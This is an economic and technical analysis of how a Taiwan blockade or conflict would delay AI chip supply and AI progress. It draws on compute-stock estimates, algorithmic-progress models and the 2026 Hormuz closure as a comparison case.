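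Governments may also protect AI. Axios notes that the Trump administration has largely shielded AI hardware from its broad tariffs. Epoch AI expects that Taiwan or South Korea would cut off other businesses before chip plants if it had to ration electricity. In the exercise with European officials described earlier, the American side expected to receive all of Taiwan's remaining chips. But wartime priorities could hurt AI companies if the armed forces needed the same chips or data centers.

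Existing data centers would keep running unless someone attacked them or their power supply. An H100 rents for more than $15,000 a year and uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices. Since the owner has already paid for the chip, even a several-fold rise in the price of power would not justify switching it off.

### Why AI could suffer more than GDP

World GDP grows by about 3% a year, so a 9.6% loss equals roughly three years of growth. AI compute grows much faster, so losing one year of growth leaves a far larger gap. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI. If no new chips had arrived that year, AI companies would have ended it with less than 40% of the compute they expected.

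Whether the gap persists depends on whether chipmakers lose only a year's output or a year's growth as well. Suppose they would have sold 100, 250 and 625 accelerators over three years. If the first year's sales vanish and production then returns to its old path, buyers end up with 875 instead of 975, a shortfall of 10%. If the plants also stop expanding for that year, the whole path shifts back a year, to sales of zero, 100 and 250, and the shortfall is 64%. A long blockade would probably be closer to the second case, because it would keep out the machines that Taiwan's plants need to expand.

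GDP models may also miss a collapse in AI investment, a limitation Bloomberg Economics acknowledges in its own model. Large sums are at stake, since TSMC's ten largest customers alone are worth $14 trillion. The largest cloud companies also have less spare cash than they used to. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that their combined capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would have to cover the difference by using savings, borrowing or selling new shares, and in a crisis investors could refuse to lend or to buy the shares.

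A fall in funding might matter little at first. SemiAnalysis argues that the big cloud companies would spend more in 2026 if they could get the chips. In a blockade, chips would be even scarcer, and a company with half its former budget might still be unable to spend it all on accelerators. The damage would come after the chip plants restarted, if companies no longer had the money to buy chips or had canceled the data centers meant to house them. This matters a great deal for AI developers because compute accounts for more than half of total spending at all three companies examined in Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

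### AI in the recessions of 2008–09 and 2020

Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares the 5% loss in a blockade to the downturns of 2008–09 and 2020. World GDP fell by about 1% in 2009 and 3% in 2020, so the comparison holds only if the losses also include the growth that economists had expected. These are still the closest recent cases, and they allow a rough test of whether AI progress slows when the economy does.

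AI research continued through the American recession that lasted from December 2007 to June 2009. In June 2009, researchers at Princeton presented ImageNet, a database of labeled pictures that later became central to modern AI. That year, a group at Stanford also showed that graphics processors could train neural networks many times faster than ordinary processors. Nobody can say how much more research there would have been without the recession. The case is also a weak guide to the present, because leading AI work could then fit within a university budget, while it now depends on investors and on hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware a year.

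The 2020 recession, which lasted only from February to April in the United States, is more informative. OpenAI published GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, that May, but it had obtained the necessary chips before the pandemic. Better evidence comes from the growth in compute used to train frontier language models, which Epoch AI puts at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four- to sixfold. This period includes the pandemic and the chip shortage of 2021. An average over several years could hide one slow year, but neither shock caused a lasting setback.

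In both recessions, however, chip plants stayed intact and able to export. TSMC's revenue even rose by about a quarter in 2020, as people stuck at home bought more electronics. These cases are good evidence that GDP can fall sharply without slowing AI for long, but almost no evidence about what happens when chip supplies stop, which is how a Taiwan conflict would differ from an ordinary recession.

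### What a useful estimate would report

An estimate of the harm to AI would need four figures, each with a range and for a stated type of conflict.

| Measure | What to report | What a one-year GDP figure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators lost | Compute not delivered in each quarter | AI chips are a tiny share of output, and other goods dominate the total |
| Time to recovery | Quarters until production returns to its old level, and until it returns to its old growth path | Everything after the first year |
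| Stock destroyed | Compute lost in damaged data centers, separate from temporary outages | GDP does not subtract destroyed equipment |
| Investment withdrawn | Planned spending on chips and data centers that companies cancel | Falling imports offset much of the fall in US investment |

The first and third should be in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100, because chips differ in speed. For example, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, but their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, because the newer chips were more powerful.

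Quarterly figures would also show the delay between lost production and lost deliveries. According to Epoch AI, factories make an accelerator's processor about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and package it about eight weeks before. Deliveries might therefore stay steady for almost four months if only the processor plants stopped, but they would fall after about two months if packaging stopped too.

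Much of the data for the first measure already exists. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a public database of sales estimates by company and chip model, based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' research. Time to recovery is much harder to estimate because it depends on the physical state of Taiwan's plants and on whether their engineers return to work. It also matters most, because it accounts for most of the difference between 450 and 1,440 lost accelerators in the example above.

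## How far the chips already installed would carry AI development

If deliveries of new AI chips stopped, AI companies could still train and run models on the chips they already have. How far those chips would take them depends on how many there are, how quickly they wear out and who controls them. It also depends on whether better software can replace additional hardware, which is still disputed.

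### The size and growth of the stock

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI accelerators with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but not all of them were running. If chips go into service one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of the year, or about 12 million if it takes two quarters.

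The stock has grown a lot since then. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting every chip sold to date. If that pace has held, total sales would now be around 50 million H100-equivalents, though this is an extrapolation.

Sales of new compute rose about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and are now rising about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

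H100-equivalents measure only rated speed, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, which have both improved faster. The 4.6-fold growth in Li's title refers to the capacity to run agents. A year without new chips would therefore leave the world with only 22% of the expected capacity, a larger shortfall than in 8-bit compute.

### The share that frontier developers use

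Most of this compute goes to other things than frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest American developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
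| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million then operating. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses. The remaining compute runs the systems that choose ads and posts, serves cloud customers and smaller AI developers, and supports work in fields such as robotics and biology.

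Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use, mostly from these companies.

Frontier developers' share of the world's compute has probably risen this year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the world's stock of compute.

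### Failures, useful life and chips in transit

Some of the best public evidence on chip failures comes from Meta. While it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption had been a permanent chip failure, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year at that rate. The true rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because a reset or repair often brings a chip back.

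A blockade would make failed accelerators hard to replace. Fans, power supplies and cables come from many countries, and technicians can take parts from broken servers to keep others running. But an accelerator's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so technicians cannot simply replace the memory when it fails. They would need a spare accelerator, and operators don't publish how many they hold.

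The age of the chips matters less at first, because most of the installed compute is new. With growth of 2.6-fold a year, 62% of it is less than a year old and only 6% is more than three years old. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, and its *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, on the grounds that they make little difference to a stock growing this quickly.

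A long interruption would change that, because after three years without deliveries even the newest chips would be three years old. If chip lifespans are at the short end of Epoch AI's range, much of the stock would then be near the end of its life. Companies often retire working chips because new ones do the same job with less electricity, but in a blockade there would be few new ones to buy, so owners would have good reason to keep their old chips running longer.

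Chips already sold but not yet running provide a small cushion, since installation takes weeks or months. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. But Epoch AI's sales figures may overstate how many chips have reached data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia and other sellers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler. Some of those chips could be in Taiwan when a blockade began. However, the figures leave out unsold chips that Nvidia and others hold in inventory.

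This cushion postpones the delay but doesn't shorten it. If installation takes three months, data centers would keep expanding for three months after deliveries stopped, but they wouldn't start expanding again until three months after deliveries resumed.

### A formula for the delay

If the stock of installed chips is 1 at the start of an interruption, it would grow to 2.6 in a normal year, an addition of 1.6. If only a fraction f of that addition arrives, the stock ends the year at 1 + 1.6f.

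On its normal path, the stock would have reached that level earlier, after ln(1 + 1.6f) / ln 2.6 years. The delay is the difference between that time and the full year:

Delay in years = 1 − ln(1 + 1.6f) / ln 2.6

For example, if a quarter of the chips arrive, the stock grows by 40% over the year. That much growth would normally take a little over four months, so the stock ends the year almost eight months behind.

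| Fraction of new chips that still arrives | Stock after one year, compared with normal | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 12 months |
| 0.1 | 45% | 10 months |
| 0.25 | 54% | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 69% | 5 months |

The first chips to get through save the most time. Raising deliveries from zero to a tenth of the normal number saves almost two months, while raising them from nine tenths to the full number saves less than one.

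The length of the delay hardly depends on how fast the stock of chips normally grows, which is useful because nobody knows what the growth rate will be when a conflict begins. If a quarter of deliveries arrive, the delay is about seven months when the stock normally quadruples each year and a little over eight when it normally grows by 60%. If no deliveries arrive, the delay equals the length of the interruption at any growth rate. But a month of delay means less lost AI progress when growth is slow.

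The formula leaves out chip failures, slow restarts and the movement of chips between users. Failures are easy to add. If 9% of the stock failed during a year without deliveries and nobody could replace those chips, the delay would rise from 12 months to about 13.

Restarts matter more, and so does whether chip plants lose only a year's output or a year's growth as well. If they lose only the output, they add 4.16 times the original stock in the second year, as they normally would. The stock then ends that year at 5.16 times its original size instead of 6.76, and the delay shrinks from 12 months to between three and four. If they lose the growth too, the delay stays at 12 months, and every further month needed to restart production lengthens it.

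### Taking compute from other uses

Movement of chips between users, the third omission, could help frontier AI considerably. The five developers in the table had 38% of the operating stock at the end of 2025, so taking over the rest would have multiplied their compute by about 2.6 at most. The stock grows by the same factor in a normal year.

AI developers could not take over all of the installed computing power. China's share, about a tenth, would be out of reach in a war. Google and Meta would be reluctant to deprive the ad systems that earn much of their revenue of chips. Rental contracts would also slow the transfer, because other customers with long-term contracts could keep their capacity. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on such contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which would protect its own supply.

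A smaller shift would still save several months. If the five developers increased their compute by half in a year without new chips, when they would otherwise have tripled it, they would fall seven to eight months behind instead of twelve.

Large amounts of compute can change hands quickly if the buyer pays enough. This year Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That deal only moved compute from one frontier developer to another, so it did little to increase the total available to them. To get chips from other industries, frontier developers would probably have to outbid them, and the hourly price of GPUs had already risen about 30% this year by May.

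Developers can't keep growing indefinitely by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of it and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They reach about 80% within five years. If the world's stock stopped growing, the same growth would take them to 80% in one year, and after that they could grow only as fast as new chips arrived.

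A developer can also move its own chips from serving customers to research. Most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. In 2025, about half went to research and training and half to serving users. OpenAI could therefore have roughly doubled its research compute by switching off ChatGPT and its other products, but it would have lost the revenue that helps pay for the chips.

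A partial shift is more realistic because customers want more than the developers can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because token counts don't account for model size. But if it is approximately right, a halt in chip deliveries would push prices up sharply. Developers could then earn the same revenue from fewer customers and use the freed chips for research.

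### From compute to capability

Software also improves, so a delay in compute need not delay AI capabilities by the same amount. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to convert one delay into the other. It measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that AI completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, growing 3.3-fold a year.

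Their model has two parts. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They estimate from two families of openly available AI models that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. Ten times the effective compute would therefore make the horizon a little under three times as long.

Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute as well:

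Growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Growth in A slows when it is above this rate, because new ideas become harder to find faster than the additional experiments can compensate, and speeds up when it is below.

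Training and experiments thus both depend on compute. If the two kinds of compute grow together, the parts combine into one equation:

Growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. (Growth here is logarithmic, so halving a fourfold yearly increase means a twofold one.)

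Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions, that the horizon should rise with training compute along the same straight line on a logarithmic chart regardless of the algorithms used. They used language models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models within a family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two families, and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

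The forecasts use OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. AI would then succeed at one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays would be longer, with one-week tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. These forecasts have not been properly tested yet, because OpenAI's compute spending is still tripling every year.

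If chips suddenly stopped arriving, algorithms would keep improving for a while, so AI progress would slow rather than stop. The proportional rule seems to imply that progress would stop, but it describes the long run. The underlying equation gives a rough estimate of the slowdown, assuming that β is 1 (Whitfill and colleagues use only the ratio λ/β) and that algorithms normally become 3.5 times as efficient each year, as they estimate. In a year with no additional compute, algorithms would still become about 2.3 times as efficient. The time horizon would grow by about 45% instead of 230%, and AI would end the year about eight months behind schedule.

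The four months saved would be lost again after deliveries resumed. In this model, the level of compute eventually determines how good the algorithms are, so algorithms would improve more slowly than usual until the delay was back to 12 months.

### Whether software could keep progress fast on fixed hardware

Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more hardware. Anyone who thinks such a feedback loop is possible would expect a chip shortage to slow AI progress much less.

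Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued for that view in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He argued that researchers short of compute can choose their experiments more carefully and run them at smaller scale. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments every year. A very large number of capable AI researchers could use these methods far better than a few thousand people can.

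The dispute is mostly about how well research labor can substitute for compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labor to their equation, giving it about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research at OpenAI and compute the other third. With the company's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

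Human staff cannot grow much faster than that, but AI labor can. With compute frozen, the same equation implies that research labor would have to grow about sevenfold a year to keep algorithms improving at their usual pace. To keep the time horizon on trend, labor would have to grow about 60-fold a year, because algorithms would also have to make up for the missing growth in training compute.

Some evidence suggests that growth of this kind is possible. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. But this doesn't measure how much the agents speed up research, and growth this fast cannot last long.

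Falling costs are better evidence, because AI systems doing research would have to run on the same fixed stock of chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly. Even a ninefold fall would let the same chips do about nine times as much AI research after a year, which is enough for the sevenfold growth but well short of 60-fold.

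Some of that fall, however, came from better chips and from larger models used to train small ones, both of which would be scarcer in a blockade. Much of the AI labor that people now expect also depends on chips that do not exist yet. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. An interruption would remove most of that compute.

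The equation with labor may also overestimate progress, because it assumes that enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether labor can do this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labor replaced compute easily. In the other, which accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as models grow, the two were complements, so additional researchers achieved little without additional chips. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

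Experiments on past algorithms suggest that a fixed stock of chips would also slow algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In small models, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the total came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute. If future breakthroughs are similar, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have trouble both finding them and benefiting from them.

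This evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, so it can't rule out that large numbers of capable AI systems doing research would do better. For an interruption of a year or less, steady but slower progress still looks most likely. Developers would have a backlog of ideas to test and plenty of waste to remove, and AI would help them with both. Keeping up the full pace would require AI labor to grow several times faster than the low end of the cost trend allows, and customers would be bidding for the same chips.

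## The 2026 war with Iran and the closure of Hormuz

No conflict has yet stopped the supply of AI chips, so the delays calculated above come from models. The closest real case is the war with Iran that began in February 2026, which closed a major sea lane and put several data centers out of action during the AI build-out. Six weeks into the war, Epoch AI forecast how a long closure might affect each part of the AI supply chain, and that forecast can be checked against what happened.

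### The strait from February to December 2026

The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on February 28. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, a fifth of the world's shipments of oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) passed through the strait, as Ehab and Choukeir note in *Iran and Oman reach accord on Strait of Hormuz, Revolutionary Guards say* (2026).

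Ships did not return after the ceasefire on April 8, and on April 13 the US Navy began its own blockade of Iranian ports. The strait reopened only after the two governments signed an interim agreement in mid-June. *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (MarineLink, 2026) reported 25 commercial crossings on June 18. That was more than five times the average for early June but far below the 120 or so a day before the war. Oil shipments recovered faster, and *Oil back to pre-war levels as Hormuz traffic rebounds* (Ramadan, Morgan and Zengerle, 2026) reported that at least 20 million barrels left the strait in one day in late June, close to the normal amount.

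This recovery lasted about three weeks. Fighting resumed on July 8, and the United States reimposed its blockade on July 14. On July 23 only one tanker crossed, and oil was back at $100 a barrel (gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Crossings Slip to Lowest in More Than Two Months* (2026)). In August Iran and Oman agreed on how to share the strait and its revenues, but Iran refused to reopen it unless the United States accepted their conditions.

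Normal shipping had not resumed by early December. Al-Monitor's *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026) reports that Iran wants the United States to end the war and lift its blockade first. Iran also said five tankers had struck mines on December 1 alone. The American blockade had redirected 163 ships by December 3, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

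Ships carrying oil, fuels and LNG still crossed the strait more than 26 times a day on average in the first 19 days of November, up from October, although Iranian attacks had increased (gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026)). More of them were small vessels, and freight and insurance cost almost as much as at the height of the war. The true number of crossings may be higher, because some ships hide their positions.

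### What Epoch AI expected in April

Epoch AI assumed that Hormuz would stay closed for many more months and rated five parts of the supply chain:

| Part of the supply chain | Threat | Risk of disruption | Importance for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants in Asia | Energy and helium shortages | Low | Critically high |
| Data centers in the United States | Energy prices | Low | High |
| Data centers in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy prices | Medium | Medium |
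| Data centers in the Gulf | Attacks and political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas revenue, caution | High | Medium to high |

The most important part was also one of the safest, because chipmakers spend little on energy compared with what they earn.

### Gas and electricity for chip plants

Power plants burn far more gas than oil, so the loss of LNG mattered more for chipmaking than the loss of oil did. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get about 30–40% of their electricity from gas. By April, gas prices in Asia and Europe had risen by about 70%.

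TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price of about 11 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that cost roughly $3 billion, around 3% of TSMC's revenue. If its electricity price had risen in the same proportion as gas prices, TSMC would have paid about another 2% of revenue. A one-year closure could almost quadruple European gas prices, according to an Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimate that Epoch AI cites. If TSMC's electricity price quadrupled, the company would pay about another 9% of revenue.

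TSMC's operating profit is more than half of its revenue. Electricity prices would therefore have to rise more than fifteenfold to eliminate that profit, even if TSMC passed none of the increase on to customers such as Nvidia. SK Hynix has similar margins.

High margins don't help if there is no electricity to buy, but Taiwan's government said that an unnamed "major" LNG producer had promised to meet the island's needs. The United States, the world's largest LNG exporter, also had good reason to help, because its AI companies need Taiwan's chips. Epoch AI concluded that only a catastrophic energy shortage would stop the chip plants.

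American data centers were even safer. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at full capacity before the war. Foreign buyers could not get more American gas by offering more money, so its price stayed stable.

In Europe and Asia, existing data centers would probably keep running, but higher energy prices could prevent new ones from being built. Cloud companies have thinner margins than chipmakers, and Epoch AI thought that a 10–20% rise in total costs might make developers cancel some projects. Developers could move some of these projects to the United States if they found sites with grid connections.

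### Helium

Chip plants use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas. The Gulf, mainly Qatar, supplies about a third of the world's helium, so the closure cut a larger share of the world's helium supply than of its LNG supply.

By one estimate, the chip industry uses 24% of the world's helium. If a third of the supply disappears, the rest is still almost three times what chipmakers need. They have to outbid other users, such as the operators of MRI scanners, and experts interviewed by The New York Times thought they could afford to. Getting the helium delivered might be harder than paying for it. South Korea said in the spring that it had enough to last through June, and Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to buy more from the United States, which produces about another third of the world's supply.

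### Money from the Gulf

Epoch AI considered Gulf investment in AI the channel most at risk. These investments reportedly total $300 billion, and the sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion. Much of the money comes from oil and gas. Pipelines that bypass Hormuz could carry only a little over 5 million of the 20 million barrels of oil that used to leave through the strait each day.

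Still, the Gulf invests only tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while worldwide spending on AI infrastructure may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon could pay for most of their data centers from their own earnings. OpenAI and Anthropic were more exposed to a loss of Gulf investment because they needed outside investors. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more".

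### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

In early March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. Iran also attacked Oracle data centers in the region, according to Epoch AI, which mentions service disruptions only at AWS. None of these sites was built for AI.

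*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the strikes weakened the buildings and cut power to the servers, and that water from the fire-fighting systems did further damage in some places. AWS divides its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers meant to fail independently. In Bahrain, the strikes damaged several zones and effectively took the whole region offline. In the UAE, they hit at least two of the three zones.

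On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. It was still replacing equipment and promised an update on restoring service "in the coming months". Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still access.

An AI developer could save a model in the same way, by keeping a copy on a few servers in another country. But if an attack destroyed a large training cluster, the developer would have to rent other accelerators or wait for new ones.

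### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt data center near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners, costing about $30 billion. It is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus led by the Emirati AI company G42. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and a warning that it could be a target. During the war, Iran has also attacked the nearby Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

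The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks* (2026), a Reuters investigation citing six people familiar with the project, reports that the first phase was going ahead with added protection against air attack. The other four gigawatts would probably be spread across several sites in the UAE. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, drone interceptors, and backup power and cooling, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how much time they would add.

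Construction of the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, finished in December, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Engineers still had to test and start up the equipment. The original plan was to have this capacity running by the end of 2026, so any delay to the first stage has been short.

### How the forecast has held up

Epoch AI's main prediction, that the war would not stop AI chip production, has held. Sales of AI compute were still growing fast in mid-2026, and Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose sharply in the third quarter.

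The third-quarter shipments are the better evidence. Processors take 16 weeks to become finished accelerators, so TSMC's plants made the ones in these TPUs between mid-March and early June, when Hormuz was almost closed. An energy or helium shortage serious enough to stop the plants in the spring would probably have reduced these shipments.

The evidence is weaker for the second half of the year. Shipments through September are little evidence of what happened after South Korea's helium reserves were due to run down. LNG also became scarce again in July. MarineLink's *Hormuz Traffic Falls to Five-Week Low as Tensions Escalate* (2026) reports that ship-tracking data showed no LNG tankers entering the strait on the weekend of July 11–12. Although sales rose, chipmakers might have produced slightly more without the war.

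Data center construction in the United States continued, as Epoch AI expected. Haranas reports that Amazon committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026 and late in the summer announced another $6 billion campus in Louisiana, bringing its plans there to about $18 billion for the year. The prediction about Europe and Asia is harder to check because companies do not always announce the projects they drop.

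In the Gulf, the war did more damage to existing data centers than to the main AI project under construction. Epoch AI had expected the fear of future attacks to cause more cancellations than the attacks themselves. So far that fear has changed the design of the UAE campus but has not stopped its construction. The article *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that the Saudi state-backed company Humain still intends to build more than six gigawatts and says it is on schedule.

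Humain was also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. That is small compared with the cost of six gigawatts, and it is little evidence of whether Gulf funds are still investing in American AI companies, so the forecast of a high risk to Gulf investment remains unresolved. Losing Gulf investment would also matter more now than in April, because the largest cloud companies' capital spending has caught up with their operating cash flow.

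### Why the Taiwan Strait is different

Hormuz is harder to replace as a shipping route than the Taiwan Strait. Ships have no other way out of the Persian Gulf, but most ships that use the Taiwan Strait could sail around the island. This is one reason Veetil and Vemmarath's model gives a much larger loss for Hormuz than for three East Asian passages combined.

For AI, the order is reversed. Hormuz carries inputs that chipmakers can buy elsewhere if they pay more than other users. Taiwan makes the chips, and if it stopped exporting them, paying more could not replace most of them. Chatham House adds that chips are harder to stockpile or substitute than oil and gas. A company that switches to a different chip may have to change its software and recertify its product.

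The Iran war also left Taiwan's ports open, so the island could replace Gulf gas with gas from other countries. A blockade of Taiwan could stop those shipments too. The success of chip plants in 2026 is therefore good evidence that they can survive a distant energy shock, but weak evidence that they could survive a conflict around the island.

Two other lessons carry over better to Taiwan. One is that a closure can last much longer than the first ceasefire suggests. The strait has been mostly shut for about eight of the past nine months, even though Iran's navy is far weaker than America's. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that a blockade of Taiwan would end within weeks.

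More than six months after a few drone strikes, AWS had still not restored full service, even though the world's chip plants were running and Amazon could order new equipment. In a war over Taiwan, the owner of a damaged AI data center might not be able to buy replacement accelerators at all.

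## A blockade that leaves Taiwan's chip plants intact

A blockade would cut off Taiwan's fuel imports, and after about two months its chip plants could be intact but without electricity. The harm to AI progress would depend largely on whether the blockade ended before then.

### A coast guard quarantine

China might begin by requiring every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan to file a declaration with Chinese authorities in advance. In one CSIS scenario, Beijing announces this requirement as part of "enhanced customs inspection rules", and its coast guard concentrates on one main port. Ships that comply can still deliver coal and gas, perhaps with some delay, so the chip plants keep running.

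A quarantine at sea would barely affect finished AI chips, because most of them leave Taiwan by air. The chips are light enough for a few planes to carry a whole quarter's output. Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. Assuming each weighs a kilogram with its packing, they would fill little more than 20 flights by a C-17, a large American military transport that can carry about 40 tons.

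Beijing could extend the inspections to aircraft. Asking airlines for cargo lists would cause little delay. Requiring planes to land in China first would disrupt shipments of AI chips far more than most other trade, because American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced accelerators to China. Nvidia could hardly send them through a Chinese airport, so the rule would amount to an air blockade on AI chips.

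A quarantine could also last a long time. It would likely cause little or no disruption to China's own trade, according to an article in The Strategist, an Australian security journal.

### Electricity if nothing gets through

A complete air and sea blockade would stop chip exports at once and chip production some weeks later. Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Almost half of its electricity comes from LNG and another 30% from coal.

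The most detailed public study of a blockade is CSIS's *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), which reports the 26 wargames mentioned earlier. It puts Taiwan's stocks at 12 days of gas, 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil. The oil is less useful than it looks, because Taiwan normally uses only 1% of it to generate electricity. Cancian and his co-authors first calculated what would happen if no ships or planes reached the island:

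| Week | What runs out | Electricity, compared with normal | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing yet | Close to 100% | Normal |
| 3 | Gas | 73% | Normal, while most other manufacturing falls by half |
| 9 | Coal | 24% | Stops |
| 21 | Oil | 17% | None |

In this model, chip plants keep running longer than other factories because the government gives them priority for power and water. But when the island's electricity supply falls to 40% of normal, chip and electronics makers lose 44% of their power so that homes stay supplied. At 20%, they get only 8% of their usual power, and nearly all production stops.

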